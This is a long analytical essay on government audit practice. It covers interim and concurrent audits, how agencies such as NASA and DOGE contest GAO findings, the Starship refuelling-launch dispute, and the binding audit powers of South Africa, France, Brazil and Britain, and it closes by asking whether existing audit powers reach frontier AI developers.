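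The memorandum came too late to affect the stop-work orders. The auditors timed it for the budget season, when Congress would be deciding what to fund. NASA had also not yet decided how much of the hardware it could reuse. But the memorandum covered only the cost of continuing. Congress would also want to know the cost of stopping, including the effects on workers, contractors and foreign partners, and the auditors left those effects to the full audit still under way.

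NASA had reason to welcome the result. In its reply, NASA objected that the projections assumed an outdated mission design, but also argued that the problems described in the memorandum supported its decision to change the programme. A quick report on a project an agency has already dropped is unlikely to embarrass the people who dropped it. The full audit may embarrass them more, because it will examine how NASA managed the cancellations.

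### Ways to shorten the lag

An interim memorandum lets auditors publish what they have established while the rest of the audit continues. It works best for facts that will not change, such as what a contract has cost so far. Readers may mistake it for the final verdict, so the auditors have to state clearly what they have not yet examined.

Auditors who review a programme every year, as GAO does with NASA's major projects, do not have to wait for a request and already know the programme. But a problem that appears just after one report may not be covered until the next, most of a year later.

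Auditors can also time their work by planning backwards from a decision. Canada's new federal pay system shows how useful this can be, and how easily events can upset the plan. The government is replacing its existing system, Phoenix, with one called Dayforce. Since 2016, Phoenix has paid some public servants late or wrongly, and others not at all. In March 2026, before Dayforce was in use, the Auditor General warned that errors among more than 233,000 unprocessed transactions could carry over into it. Officials still had time to clear them. Global News' *Progress on Phoenix pay system backlog is ‘limited,’ auditor general finds* (2026) adds that the estimated cost of more than $4.2 billion left out departments' own spending on the change.

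In January 2026, after auditors had finished collecting evidence on Canada's new government pay system, the government cut about three years from the schedule for moving departments to Dayforce, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* (2026). The auditors could point out that this left much less time to clear the backlog, but they had not audited the new schedule. Their report will still be useful for a decision about money, because it gave Parliament nine months' warning of what to look for in the project's cost estimates. In a hearing on openparliament.ca, an MP read out a passage saying that officials must deliver detailed estimates by December 2026 if the project is to receive more than the $565.9 million first approved.

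Some governments routinely schedule reviews at such points. A gateway review is a short examination at a set stage of a project, usually before its sponsors commit to the next one. Parliament of Australia's *Evidence received* covers these reviews as part of an inquiry into government computer projects. However, a gateway review usually goes to the project's sponsor, and if nobody publishes it, the legislature and the public learn nothing from it. An audit body could review projects at the same stages and publish its own report.

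Standing access gives auditors a continuing right to see certain records without requesting them for each audit. It would have prevented much of the argument in the DOGE case. Cost reports, test logs and risk registers are good candidates because programmes produce them anyway.

Resident auditors work at the site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at power plants. They can notice the same day if a test is cut short. But they are expensive, and auditors who spend every day with the engineers may find it harder to criticise them. Rotating the auditors reduces that risk.

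When Congress needs an answer within days, GAO often gives technical assistance instead of starting an audit. It did so more than 640 times in the 2025 financial year, through briefings on earlier work, data analysis and comments on draft laws. This assistance is quick because it mostly draws on what GAO already knows, so it is little help with a programme GAO has never examined.

### Should auditors work during a programme?

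The case for concurrent audit is that people can still act on the findings. In 2021 NASA signed a contract that aimed to have the HALO module ready for launch in November 2024, although several schedule analyses gave that date less than a 1 per cent chance. Two years later, a review board put the chance of meeting a revised date, October 2025, at zero. Auditors who publish such figures promptly give Congress years to question the date, rather than only explaining afterwards why NASA missed it.

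One objection is that auditors who work alongside a programme come to share responsibility for it. The Yellow Book treats this as a threat to independence, because auditors who have helped to make a decision may later have to judge their own advice. Suppose the railway ministry asks its resident auditors whether five weeks of testing is enough, and they reply that it is, provided engineers watch the first trains closely. If the signals then fail, those auditors can't credibly investigate why the ministry shortened the tests, and the ministry can defend itself by saying that its own auditors agreed.

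Auditors who examine a programme while it is still running also have less evidence, because nobody yet knows how it will turn out, and they have to rely more on forecasts. Managers may become more guarded if they know that an outsider reads their risk register every month, which would make one of the auditors' best sources less useful.

Supporters of concurrent audit reply that auditors should report facts and risks and leave the decision to others. Before the line opened, the resident auditors would report publicly that the contract required twelve weeks of tests at full traffic and that the supplier had completed five weeks at half traffic. The minister could still open the line, but the public would know about the shortfall. NASA's inspector general followed a similar rule on manual control of the lunar lander, describing the risk and leaving the choice to NASA.

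This answers most of the first objection, though auditors can also become involved by keeping quiet. If they had seen the test logs and published nothing, the ministry could say they knew and raised no concern. Resident auditors therefore need to publish regular, dated reports that state clearly what they did not check. The audit body can also give the later audit to different staff, which is easier for a large office than for one that is losing posts.

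The objection about evidence applies more to predictions, such as a final cost, than to present facts, such as a missing plan or a test that has not taken place. The inspector general's projection for the launch tower fell by half a billion dollars in two years. The Canadian auditors needed no forecast to find in 2019 that 213 call centres had no final plan, and the work ended a year later without reaching those centres. Concurrent auditors will still miss things, as the 2019 auditors missed the error in the tender, so a legislature that pays for concurrent audits also needs audits after the work has ended.

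## When executives contest published findings

Officials and executives often reject what auditors publish about their programmes, and their objections can be of several different kinds. Suppose the railway's auditors report that three lines opened after five weeks of tests at half traffic, and warn that the other eight will probably break down if the ministry tests them the same way. The minister could object in at least five ways, and each would need different evidence to settle it.

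| What the minister denies | What the minister might reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors' authority | The law does not let you audit signalling tests | The wording of the audit law, and a court if the two sides still disagree |
| The facts | The tests lasted nine weeks | Dated test logs, preferably ones that neither side can edit |
| The method | You left out the tests we ran at night | The contract's definition of a test, and a recount done both ways |
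| The forecast | The other eight lines will run perfectly well | How the lines perform later; until then, the assumptions behind each prediction |
| The relevance | We replaced that supplier last month | Whether the cause of the problem survived the change |

An objection to the auditors' authority does not affect whether a finding is true. NOAA argued that GAO could not audit at the request of a ranking member, but that argument did not settle whether DOGE's staff had protected the agency's data.

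Factual disputes are the easiest to settle, as long as the records exist and both sides can see them. Disputes last longer when they concern method, because both sides' calculations may be correct. In the same year, for example, GAO and NASA's inspector general reported very different delays for SpaceX's lander because they measured from different schedules. The best remedy is to publish both results and explain what each one measures.

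Records cannot show in advance whether a forecast is right, but auditors can state its assumptions so that others can test each one. Executives commonly object that a finding is no longer relevant, because technology programmes often change while auditors are still writing, and some of these objections are valid. But a finding still matters if its cause remains, as it would if the railway ministry changed its supplier and kept the rule that lets its offices shorten tests.

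Officials can also accept every fact in an audit and still refuse its recommendation. They may think the remedy costs too much, or that no law requires it. Evidence helps less in these disputes because they are about what should be done.

### Comments on the draft

The Yellow Book requires American public auditors to seek the audited body's views before they publish, and to report what officials think of the findings and recommendations. If an objection is sound and supported by evidence, the auditors change the report. If they reject it, they explain why in the report.

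GAO publishes a report even if the agency doesn't comment on the draft, and notes that it received no comments. The U.S. Code limits the comment period to 30 days, unless the agency shows that it needs longer and that the extra time would probably make the report more accurate.

An agency can send auditors technical corrections, which they usually work into the text, and formal comments, often a letter from a senior official, that state whether it agrees with each recommendation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of how federal agencies used AI and followed the rules on it, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten agencies agreed, three agreed in part, four took no position and one disagreed. The White House budget office agreed with one recommendation it received and rejected another.

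The budget office's objection turned out to be right. GAO had recommended that it publish a roadmap for its guidance on AI. The office replied that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after GAO sent out the draft report, already listed the actions it had to take and their deadlines. The dispute was therefore about whether the recommendation was still relevant. GAO kept it but noted in the final report that the order would satisfy it. In July 2024 GAO found that the order fully did so and closed the recommendation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

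An objection can also lead auditors to reword a recommendation without dropping it. In 2017 GAO advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to identify the information it would collect on whether a national manufacturing plan was working. The office answered that it already had a way to collect information. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), GAO then reworded the recommendation to focus on which information the office needed, and kept pressing for it.

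The audited body writes the formal reply to an audit. For the lunar lander this is NASA, so SpaceX's executives do not write it. In December 2022, Congress partly filled this gap for audits by inspectors general. A company named in an unclassified audit report now has 30 days to send a written response, which the inspector general must attach to the report.

An official who sends formal comments knows that the auditors will check them and may rebut them in the same document. A social media post or press statement avoids this scrutiny. It usually comes after the auditors have finished and published their report, its author does not have to supply evidence, and the auditors do not print an answer beside it. Many of the people who see it will never open the report.

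### The science office's disagreement

In the 2023 AI audit, only the Office of Science and Technology Policy rejected its recommendation outright, and it gave a legal reason.

A 2019 executive order made the office and a committee responsible for deciding which agencies counted as regulators of AI. A later memorandum required those agencies to plan how they would regulate it. GAO found that the office had not told the agencies which of them it had chosen, and recommended that it do so. The office replied that the order required it to choose the agencies but not to tell them. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024) responded that some agencies had told the auditors they did not know they were on the list, and so were not certain which requirements applied to them.

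Both sides could be right. The text of the order settles the office's point, and GAO did not claim otherwise. The agencies' statements support GAO's point. They disagreed over whether the office should do something useful that no rule required, and performance auditors can recommend more than the law demands. GAO seems to have the better argument, because a rule can hardly guide an agency that does not know the rule applies to it.

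FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* pointed out that the office under President Biden was relying on an order from President Trump's first term. GAO made the recommendation a priority in August 2024 and removed that status in June 2025, while still asking the office, by then under Trump, to carry it out. The recommendation is not among the four priorities in GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). GAO still held its position but had decided that other matters were more pressing.

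### The audit of DOGE's claimed savings

GAO had far less debate with DOGE. From February 2025, DOGE ran a web page called the Wall of Receipts, which listed the contracts, grants and leases it had ended and the money it said this saved. By July 2026 DOGE claimed $215 billion in savings on the page, including $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases. Democratic senators Gary Peters and Richard Blumenthal asked GAO to check the $110 billion. GAO published *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) on 6 August, after 14 months' work and a month before the separate audit of DOGE's access to data.

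The auditors looked up DOGE's entries in the government's own spending records and tried to reproduce the savings figures.

| Type | Entries on the page | Savings claimed | What GAO established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13,440 | $61.0 billion | Agencies had wholly or partly terminated the contracts behind 43 per cent of the savings |
| Grants | 15,887 | $49.2 billion | GAO could reproduce the figures for about 4 per cent of the savings |
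| Leases | 264 | $113 million | The entries added up to only $53.5 million, and GAO put the savings at $31.8 million |

DOGE said it calculated savings by taking a contract's total possible value, including optional extra years, and subtracting the money the agency had already committed. Ending a contract worth up to $10 million, with $4 million committed, would count as a saving of $6 million, even if the agency had never intended to use the optional years.

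GAO found that DOGE had followed this method for only $16.8 billion of the contract savings. Another $12.7 billion matched real cuts in contracts' funds or value, but DOGE had calculated the savings differently. GAO could not determine how DOGE had calculated $24.3 billion, and it could not identify the contracts behind the remaining $7.2 billion. It would have identified fewer contracts if its staff had not downloaded details of foreign aid contracts before those details disappeared from the page in March 2025.

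GAO could not check DOGE's method for grants, because the public spending database does not record a grant's total value. It tried three other formulas, which matched DOGE's figures for 2,334 grants. The remaining grants account for 96 per cent of the claimed grant savings, or $47.3 billion. GAO wrote that it could not tell from the data whether DOGE had overstated or understated those savings.

Some news reports misstated GAO's findings. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's DOGE savings claims exposed* (2026) reported that DOGE itself could not verify the 96 per cent, and that $27.4 billion in savings came from contracts "never executed". The $27.4 billion came from 2,503 existing contracts that agencies had taken no action to terminate, though they might still have cut them in other ways. MeriTalk's *GAO Says DOGE 'Wall of Receipts' Contains Inaccurate Savings Estimates* (2026) applied the 96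 per cent to all of DOGE's claimed savings, but it covers only the grants. An official who wanted to attack the audit could easily refute these reports without addressing GAO's actual findings.

Several of the errors are factual and can be checked against records. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for computer support at military hospitals and clinics. Defence officials told GAO that they had met DOGE and that it had agreed to leave the contract alone, and the contract records show no cut. DOGE kept the $1.7 billion claim on its page. It did remove 415 leases from the list after agencies decided to keep them, but the stated total for the remaining leases was still more than twice the sum of their entries.

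Other cases depend on what counts as a saving. The Air Force lowered the maximum value of a contract to modernise its bases' computer networks by $3.75 billion, and DOGE claimed $4 billion in savings. GAO treats a lower ceiling as a possible way to avoid future costs, because an agency can raise the ceiling again or buy the same work another way, though a supporter of DOGE could fairly call it a real restraint on spending. The Air Force cut more than $28 million from a contract for financial management software, then hired the same company, without competition, to finish the same work for $27.4 million. Agencies' spending on the same needs over the next few years would show which reductions were real savings.

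GAO also examined 21 contracts at the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, and found that agencies had taken back $77.8 million. This sample cannot support an estimate for all the contracts. Not every error favoured DOGE, which had claimed nothing for a Covid-19 testing contract from which the health department took back about $50 million.

DOGE did not answer GAO's written questions, agree to an interview or comment on the draft. ABC News asked Elon Musk, who led DOGE in its early months, and the White House for comment and received no immediate response, according to Hindustan Times. The White House had said in July that it would not publish a final report on DOGE's performance, MeriTalk noted. The closest DOGE came to a defence was a notice on the web page that the data covered only some of the terminations and might not match government databases.

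By staying silent, DOGE lost the chance to make its best points. State Department officials told GAO that staff cuts at the foreign aid agency had left several thousand terminated contracts unmarked in the procurement database. GAO acknowledged that this might have slightly inflated the share of savings it attributed to contracts that were still running. DOGE might have known of other gaps. Its silence also weakened the audit, because GAO could not establish why DOGE had not disclosed the problems with its data. GAO's only recommendation was that the page prominently display its known problems and limits.

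The senators who request an audit can also go further than its findings. Senator Peters called DOGE "slapdash and deceptive", according to ABC News' *DOGE overstated savings on federal 'receipts' website, auditors find* (2026). GAO found errors and missing explanations but did not find that anyone intended to deceive.

### The Starship launch count

Musk, who is also the chief executive of SpaceX, has publicly rejected two estimates of how many launches Starship would need to put astronauts on the Moon. People sometimes treat these estimates as audit findings, but neither was one.

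The 2021 figure came from a legal ruling. Besides auditing, GAO decides protests from companies that have lost bids for government contracts. Blue Origin and Dynetics, another bidder, protested that year when NASA gave the lander contract to SpaceX alone. Among other things, they argued that NASA had excused SpaceX from a safety requirement to hold a flight readiness review two weeks before the launch of each part of its system. SpaceX had proposed one review for the whole system.

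GAO's *Blue Origin Federation, LLC; Dynetics, Inc.-A Leidos Company* (2021) quotes a letter in which NASA told SpaceX that a separate review for every launch would not fit its plan for "fourteen launches, each spaced only twelve days apart". A review two weeks before each launch would have taken place before the previous tanker had launched. SpaceNews gave the total as 16 launches: the lander, 14 tankers and one vehicle whose purpose GAO redacted from the public version. GAO agreed that the rules required a review before every launch, but decided that NASA's lapse had not affected who won. It rejected the protests without making its own estimate of the number of launches, and the number Musk disputed came from SpaceX's bid.

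Musk replied on social media that 16 flights was "extremely unlikely". Based on the payload he projected for Starship, he expected that filling the lander's tanks would take at most 8 flights, and perhaps as few as 4. He was counting only tankers, so his maximum of 8 should be compared with 14 tanker flights.

The argument resumed on 22 October 2026, at a public meeting of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said, "I think the last estimate is around 22 flights." Musk replied on X that this was "way too high" and that the real number would be "more like 6 to 8" (Phelan, 2026, *NASA Safety Panel Says a Starship Moon Landing Needs 22 Launches*). Precourt did not name Starship, according to *Starship, servono circa 22 lanci per il lander lunare di Artemis*, on the Italian news site TecnoAndroid. But he almost certainly meant Starship, because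 Blue Origin's lander will not need refuelling in orbit on its first mission.

NASA's own figures have also varied. TecnoAndroid reports that in 2023 the head of the lander programme would not give a number, and later suggested a figure between the high single digits and the low double digits. Other officials' estimates reached just under twenty.

Most of the variation comes from uncertainty about how much propellant each tanker can deliver and how much of it is lost. The number of flights is the propellant the lander needs divided by the amount that reaches it from each tanker, rounded up. To use illustrative figures, if the lander needs 1,200 tonnes and each tanker delivers 150 tonnes with no losses, it takes 8 flights. At 200 tonnes per tanker, it takes 6. If each tanker delivers only 70 tonnes and a fifth of that is lost, 56 tonnes remain and it takes 22.

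Some propellant is lost during each transfer, and more boils away the longer it waits in orbit, so slower launches increase the losses. If the depot lost 2 tonnes a day, a tanker arriving every 12 days would first have to replace 24 tonnes, compared with 7 tonnes at two launches a week. Teslarati's *The Starship moon landing number NASA and Elon Musk can't agree on* relays an estimate by Eric Berger, a space journalist at Ars Technica, that 22 flights would take about three months even at two launches a week.

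NASA appears to be working from what Starship can lift now, while Musk assumes a more powerful version, according to Teslarati. The day after the meeting, NASA's leaders gave some support to both estimates. Jeremy Parsons, who manages the Artemis programme, said NASA was "definitely not tracking as high as 22" and that 6 to 8 was closer to SpaceX's plans. Thomas's *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon* reports that Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, called the lower range Starship's "ultimate potential end state". Both estimates could be right if today's rocket needs 22 launches and a mature one needs 6 to 8. Which estimate applies to a 2028 landing depends on which version SpaceX is flying by then.

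Neither Precourt nor Musk published a calculation, so outsiders cannot check their assumptions. The panel only advises NASA, so a member can pass on a figure from memory at a meeting. An auditor would have to show where the figure came from and give NASA a draft to correct. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026), an article on SpacePolicyOnline, reports that the panel will recommend that Isaacman re-examine the plans for the first landing, though he is free to decline.

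Musk's answer also does not resolve the panel's main worry. Precourt raised the number while warning that the first landing would depend on many things nobody has done before. Even 6 to 8 flights would require SpaceX to repeatedly transfer propellant between two vehicles, which it has not yet done once. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, says the company aims to try it in early 2027, according to Thomas. SpaceX could use that test to measure how much propellant is lost in a transfer, and later tanker flights would show how much each can carry. Measuring boil-off over a whole refuelling campaign would require a depot that stays in orbit for weeks or months.

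## Enforcement: what obliges anyone to act on a finding

An audited body can accept a finding in full and still do nothing about it. Auditors usually have much stronger powers to obtain records than to compel action. If the railway ministry hid its test logs, auditors with GAO's powers could ask a court to order their release, though GAO's one lawsuit of that kind failed. But if the ministry handed over the logs, agreed that it had cut the tests short, and kept the rule that let it do so, the auditors could not go to court, because their recommendations are not legally binding.

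GAO's recommendations do not bind anyone, and neither do those of most inspectors general. American law mostly requires agencies to respond to them. An agency head must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about a GAO recommendation. Agencies have six months to decide how they will respond to an inspector general's recommendation and a year to finish the work, and the inspector general lists overdue cases in reports to Congress.

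Agencies nearly always follow GAO's rulings on bid protests, although these, like its audit recommendations, are not binding. A losing bidder has money at stake and can take the same complaint to a federal court. Few people have such a direct interest in whether NASA follows an audit recommendation to improve a cost estimate.

### Pressure from Congress and the public

GAO tracks each recommendation in a public database until the agency has acted or the recommendation no longer makes sense. It marks the most valuable ones as priorities and writes to the heads of most agencies about them every year, with copies to the relevant committees of Congress. It sent 31 of these letters in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

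A committee interested in a finding can hold a hearing. GAO's staff testified 46 times that year, against a target of 90, a shortfall GAO attributes partly to committees holding fewer hearings. Members of Congress and witnesses cited its work in more than 185 other hearings, so committees still hear its findings, though without an auditor there to answer an official's objections.

Congress can apply more pressure through the budget. The Navy planned to spend more than $22 billion on 20 frigates, a class of small warship. In May 2024 GAO reported that the Navy had started building the first one before finishing the design, and that this had badly delayed the first six. That July GAO gave congressional staff a fact sheet on whether the Navy could realistically buy a seventh in 2025. The following March, Congress gave the programme about $1 billion less than the Navy had requested, the price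 of one ship. Congress could do this whether or not the Navy agreed with GAO. But this only works on bodies that depend on public money, and a company that sells AI models to the public mostly does not.

Congress can also write a recommendation into law. Brown told senators that the spending bills for 2026 contained more than 30 instructions to agencies based on GAO's work. GAO also asked Congress to let the Social Security Administration share its full record of deaths with the Treasury, to stop payments to dead people. Congress allowed this for three years. The Treasury credited the data with identifying, preventing or recovering $109 million of wrong payments in the first year, and Congress then made the arrangement permanent.

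Congress can take many years to act on GAO's recommendations. In January 2008 GAO suggested closer control of the cost of experimental schemes in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and Congress passed a law to that effect in July 2025. GAO (2026) counted 277 open recommendations to Congress in April 2026. The oldest, on food safety, dates from 2001. Congress had fully dealt with 11 in about a year, and at that rate it would need about 25 years to clear the list, even if GAO added nothing to it.

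Publicity is harder to assess, because press coverage often leads to hearings or budget cuts. Publicity probably works best on officials who need the goodwill of Congress or the public. DOGE, which had the President's support, did not answer GAO's questions about its savings page.

### What the implementation rate measures

In January 2026 GAO reported that agencies had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations it had made five years earlier. NASA's rate was 72 per cent. In a letter to Jared Isaacman that August, GAO wrote that NASA had 46 open recommendations in July, four of them priorities. It added that NASA had not implemented any priority recommendation in the past year.

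The government-wide rate of 77 per cent missed GAO's target of 80 per cent, and would have been lower under the old method. Until 2025 GAO measured after four years, and its last figure on that basis was 70 per cent. GAO said it moved to five years because more problems now involve several agencies and take longer to fix. Both figures appear to describe the same recommendations, made in 2020, which is four years before 2024 and five years before 2025. If so, the rise from 70 to 77 per cent shows how much agencies got done in the extra year, not that they have become more cooperative.

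The rate also counts every recommendation equally. GAO's *NASA Lunar Programs* (2019) made six recommendations, and NASA agreed with all of them. It has since implemented four:

- It scheduled regular reviews to check that the requirements of its lunar programmes fit together.
- It published documents explaining why it had chosen its plan for returning to the Moon.
- It changed its policies on when managers must compare alternatives before choosing a plan.
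- It calculated a joint cost and schedule confidence level for Gateway, the planned station in lunar orbit.

Three of these mainly involved meetings, documents or new rules. The Gateway analysis took real work, but a little over two years later NASA announced that it was pausing the station. GAO then closed a fifth recommendation, about Gateway's schedule, as no longer valid. The sixth was to produce the cost of the whole first landing mission, which NASA has not done. NASA has therefore carried out four of the six recommendations, but Congress still lacks the figure that would help it most in deciding whether it can afford the landing.

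A recommendation can also lapse if an agency waits long enough. In June 2019 GAO advised NASA to update its cost estimate for Orion to match a launch date of April 2023. NASA had not done so by the time the launch slipped, and in 2021 GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented because NASA could no longer act on it.

An audit body that reports its own implementation rate has an incentive to recommend changes it expects agencies to make. A revised handbook counts as much towards GAO's 80 per cent implementation rate as a change that an agency's leaders would fight. It is not possible to tell from GAO's published figures whether its staff hold back for this reason, though its persistence over the Moon landing estimate suggests that they do not always. GAO also reports the money its work saves, $62.7 billion in the 2025 financial year, which gives more weight to important changes. But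 that total depends on a few large items, and more than a quarter of it came from better fraud checks on pandemic loans to small businesses.

### The missing cost of a Moon landing

In December 2019, when NASA planned to land astronauts in 2024 on Artemis III, GAO asked for a life-cycle cost estimate of the mission. NASA promised a preliminary figure by the end of 2020.

By April 2020 GAO had made the estimate one of 12 priority recommendations to NASA. It repeated the request while the landing date moved further away. GAO still expected a landing by the end of 2024 (GAO, 2021), then by 2025 in its 2022 letter. A later letter, posted by NASA Watch, put the landing in 2027, and the letter of August 2026 put it in 2028. NASA had still not produced an estimate by August 2026.

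In February 2025 NASA told GAO that it would commit to a cost and schedule for each project, such as the lander, but not for a mission as a whole. It said that it already had tools for reporting on its missions, and that assessing costs flight by flight could hinder innovation and make the programme harder to sustain. NASA has a reasonable point, because several missions share the same factories, launch pads and engineers, and any split of those costs between flights is partly arbitrary. GAO replied that the project commitments leave gaps. The one for the Moon rocket, for example, covered only the first Artemis flight.

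NASA confirmed in June 2026 that it would take no further action. Artemis III is now a test in Earth orbit, and GAO has kept the recommendation open for whichever mission lands on the Moon first. In its August letter, GAO noted that Congress can write recommendations into law, hold hearings on them or withhold money. Unless Congress takes a step like these, NASA can keep refusing.

### South Africa's certificates of debt

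South African auditors can order officials to act. Before 2019 the Auditor-General of South Africa (AGSA) could only report problems and recommend improvements. *The Auditor-General's new teeth in action*, from the Dullah Omar Institute at the University of the Western Cape, explains that amendments to the Public Audit Act then gave the Auditor-General powers over "material irregularities". These are cases of unlawful conduct, fraud, theft or breach of duty that cause, or are likely to cause, financial loss or other significant harm.

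The process starts with the accounting officer, the official legally responsible for a body's money. In a municipality this is the municipal manager.

1. The auditors notify the accounting officer, who proposes and carries out a remedy.
2. If the response is inadequate, the auditors put recommendations in the audit report.
3. If that fails, they order remedial action. The order is binding and can require the officer to work out the loss and recover it from the people responsible.
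4. If the officer still does not comply, the Auditor-General may issue a certificate of debt, which makes the officer repay the loss personally. The officer can first argue against it in writing and in person.

In a municipality, the mayor must then collect the money. The auditors can also refer a case to criminal or other investigators.

The Auditor-General issued the first certificate, for R4.6 million (then roughly $270,000), on 14 November 2025, more than six years after gaining the power to do so. A contractor supplying water by tanker to Ngaka Modiri Molema, a district municipality, had overcharged for hours and distances in three consecutive years. The municipal manager acknowledged the auditors' findings but did not stop the overcharging or recover the money.

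The table combines two AGSA reports, the *Consolidated General Report on Local Government Audit Outcomes 2024-25* and the *Consolidated General Report on National and Provincial Audit Outcomes 2023-24*. The bottom row shows the position in June 2026.

| | Municipalities | National and provincial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Material irregularities found since 2019 | 516 | 292 |
| Share resolved | 51 per cent | 48 per cent |
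| Losses recovered, being recovered or prevented | R1.69 billion | R3.39 billion |
| Certificates of debt | One, with the process begun in three more cases | None |

These results are respectable but hard to interpret. Auditors had used their stronger powers, or were deciding whether to, in only 158 of the 516 municipal cases, so a warning was often enough. Nobody knows how many managers would have fixed the problem without one. The municipal cases involving non-compliance or suspected fraud had cost an estimated R10.23 billion, about six times the sum in the table, which includes money not yet recovered. AGSA concluded that the process "is not yet having the desired impact in local government". The 2024–25 audits still found serious breaches of the law at 84 per cent of municipalities.

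A municipal manager can also escape liability by leaving before the Auditor-General issues a certificate, and the Dullah Omar Institute reports that some municipalities have rotated their managers to exploit this. A successor must carry out the remedial action but usually gets extra time. The Auditor-General does not issue certificates to councillors or mayors, who often influence the decisions that cause losses.

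Referrals to investigators have recovered little money so far. Parliament of South Africa (2026) reported in May that auditors had referred 32 irregularities to the Special Investigating Unit, an anti-corruption body. The unit had finished eight investigations and recovered a little over R6.3 million. It needs a presidential proclamation to investigate each referral, and these have often been slow to arrive.

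### Audit courts in France and Brazil

France's Cour des comptes publishes performance audits, whose recommendations are not binding, but it can also try officials. For a long time its judges mainly held the state's accountants personally liable for missing or wrongly paid sums, and ministers often forgave much of the debt. Since January 2023, new rules have let the court fine any public manager up to six months' pay for a serious breach of financial rules that causes a significant loss. It delivered its first judgment under them in May 2023, in a case about the company running Grenoble's exhibition centre. Ministers are exempt from these fines, just as South African mayors are exempt from certificates of debt.

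Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União, has wider powers and uses them routinely. It can fine officials, order them to repay losses, ban them from senior posts for several years and suspend a tender before the government signs a contract. The state can enforce the audit court's payment orders in the ordinary courts without a new trial. Under the constitution, Congress decides first whether to suspend a contract already signed. If Congress and the government do nothing for 90 days, the audit court can decide.

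Even these powers have political limits. In 2009 the Brazilian court reported signs of serious irregularities in several projects of Petrobras, the state oil company, including the Abreu e Lima refinery. Congress barred funding for the projects in the 2010 budget. President Lula vetoed the ban, citing the jobs that would be lost, and construction continued. Investigators later uncovered large-scale bribery among the refinery's contractors.

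### Britain's written replies

Britain's National Audit Office cannot order anyone to act. But the Public Accounts Committee questions officials about the office's reports and then makes its own recommendations. The government answers each committee report in a document called a Treasury minute, normally within two months. It accepts or rejects every recommendation, explains any rejections, and sets a target date for each one it accepts. Regular progress reports list which recommendations it has carried out.

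Governments accept most of the committee's recommendations. As with GAO's rate, this partly reflects what the committee chose to ask for, and a department can accept a recommendation and then miss the deadline. But the government's reply puts refusals on record, so the committee can question them at the next hearing.

Britain makes it harder to refuse to act on a finding when money is involved. A department's top official is personally answerable to the committee for its spending, and must object if a minister's spending plan is improper or poor value. The minister can then proceed only by written order, which the auditors see. In 2015 the most senior official at the Cabinet Office objected to a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a children's charity. Ministers ordered the grant anyway, and the charity closed that August. The objection did not save the money, but it made public that ministers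 had decided to spend it.

### Should an auditor's decision bind?

Supporters of binding powers can point to cases where everyone else who could have acted did not. The auditors had told the South African municipality about the overcharging year after year, and nobody stopped it. A personal debt gave the manager a reason to care, which a published finding had not done. Auditors also need to use such a power less often because they can threaten to use it.

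But binding powers generally apply to broken rules and lost money, and many of the most useful audit findings involve neither. NASA broke no law by declining to estimate the cost of a landing, so a South African auditor probably could not have ordered the estimate. French judges do not fine managers for ignoring advice about efficiency. Giving GAO binding powers would therefore change less than it might seem, unless Congress first made good practice on cost estimates a legal duty.

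An auditor who gives orders takes on part of the manager's job. This threatens independence more than a resident auditor's advice does, because the ministry has to obey an order. If the railway's auditors could require twelve weeks of tests on every remaining line, the ministry would blame them for the delay. AGSA's leaders seem aware of the danger. The Auditor-General, Tsakani Maluleke, wrote that the new powers were "never intended to substitute" for the duties of managers, mayors and legislatures. *AGSA warns against reliance on certificates of debt for municipal accountability* (Qoyo, 2026) reports that Thomas Mamogwe, a senior AGSA official, told provincial legislators in June, "If we get to a certificate of debt, it means the system has failed." Legislators could see many of the same problems in municipal reports before any auditor arrived.

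Binding powers also draw auditors into legal disputes. Mamogwe described each certificate as a legal process with legal costs, in which officials must have a chance to respond. The process usually takes years, because auditors make recommendations in the first year and order remedial action in the second. Recovering the money may then lead to more litigation. Auditors who expect to defend a finding in court need stronger proof, so they may leave out warnings about risks they cannot yet prove. Officials who could lose their own money have more reason to withhold records and consult a lawyer before an interview. South Africa's auditors already face formal disputes over ordinary findings, and these disputes delayed the 2024–25 audits of Johannesburg, Cape Town and Ekurhuleni.

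Personal penalties can discourage good decisions as well as bad ones. Officials in Brazil complained of a "blackout of pens", in which civil servants refused to sign anything that an audit court might later question. In 2018 Brazil's Congress limited officials' personal liability to deliberate wrongdoing and gross error, and told audit courts and judges to consider the practical consequences of their decisions.

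A legislature can avoid some of these problems by having another body issue the orders. Gujarat's pollution auditors only measured, and the state regulator imposed the penalties. This keeps the auditor out of management and most litigation, but it works only if the enforcer acts, and South Africa's mayors rarely acted on the cases auditors brought them. A legislature can also require the audited body to reply but let it choose the remedy, as Britain does. Under that approach, NASA could still have refused to estimate the cost of a landing, but a named official would have had to defend the refusal to Congress. Instead, NASA's final answer appeared as a status update in GAO's recommendations database.

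## What existing audit powers reach in frontier AI

An AI company that trains a model with its own money could dispute GAO's authority to request a cost estimate, and would probably be right. NASA refused to estimate the cost of a Moon landing, but it never disputed that GAO could request an estimate.

GAO's existing powers fall well short of a power to audit a frontier AI developer. The idea that government auditors can already audit frontier AI rests on four facts: GAO reviews large technology programmes, it can subpoena private companies, leading AI developers work for the US government under contract, and in 2026 GAO secretly tested four of their chatbots and published the results.

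### Programmes, subpoenas and contracts

GAO's technology audits concern programmes that the government carries out. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, GAO describes its work as examining "how taxpayer dollars are spent". GAO can audit SpaceX's lunar lander project because NASA wrote the requirements, pays for the work and answers to Congress for it. No agency ordered the training of Claude or Gemini, so auditors would have no government baseline to measure against and no agency head to receive their recommendations.

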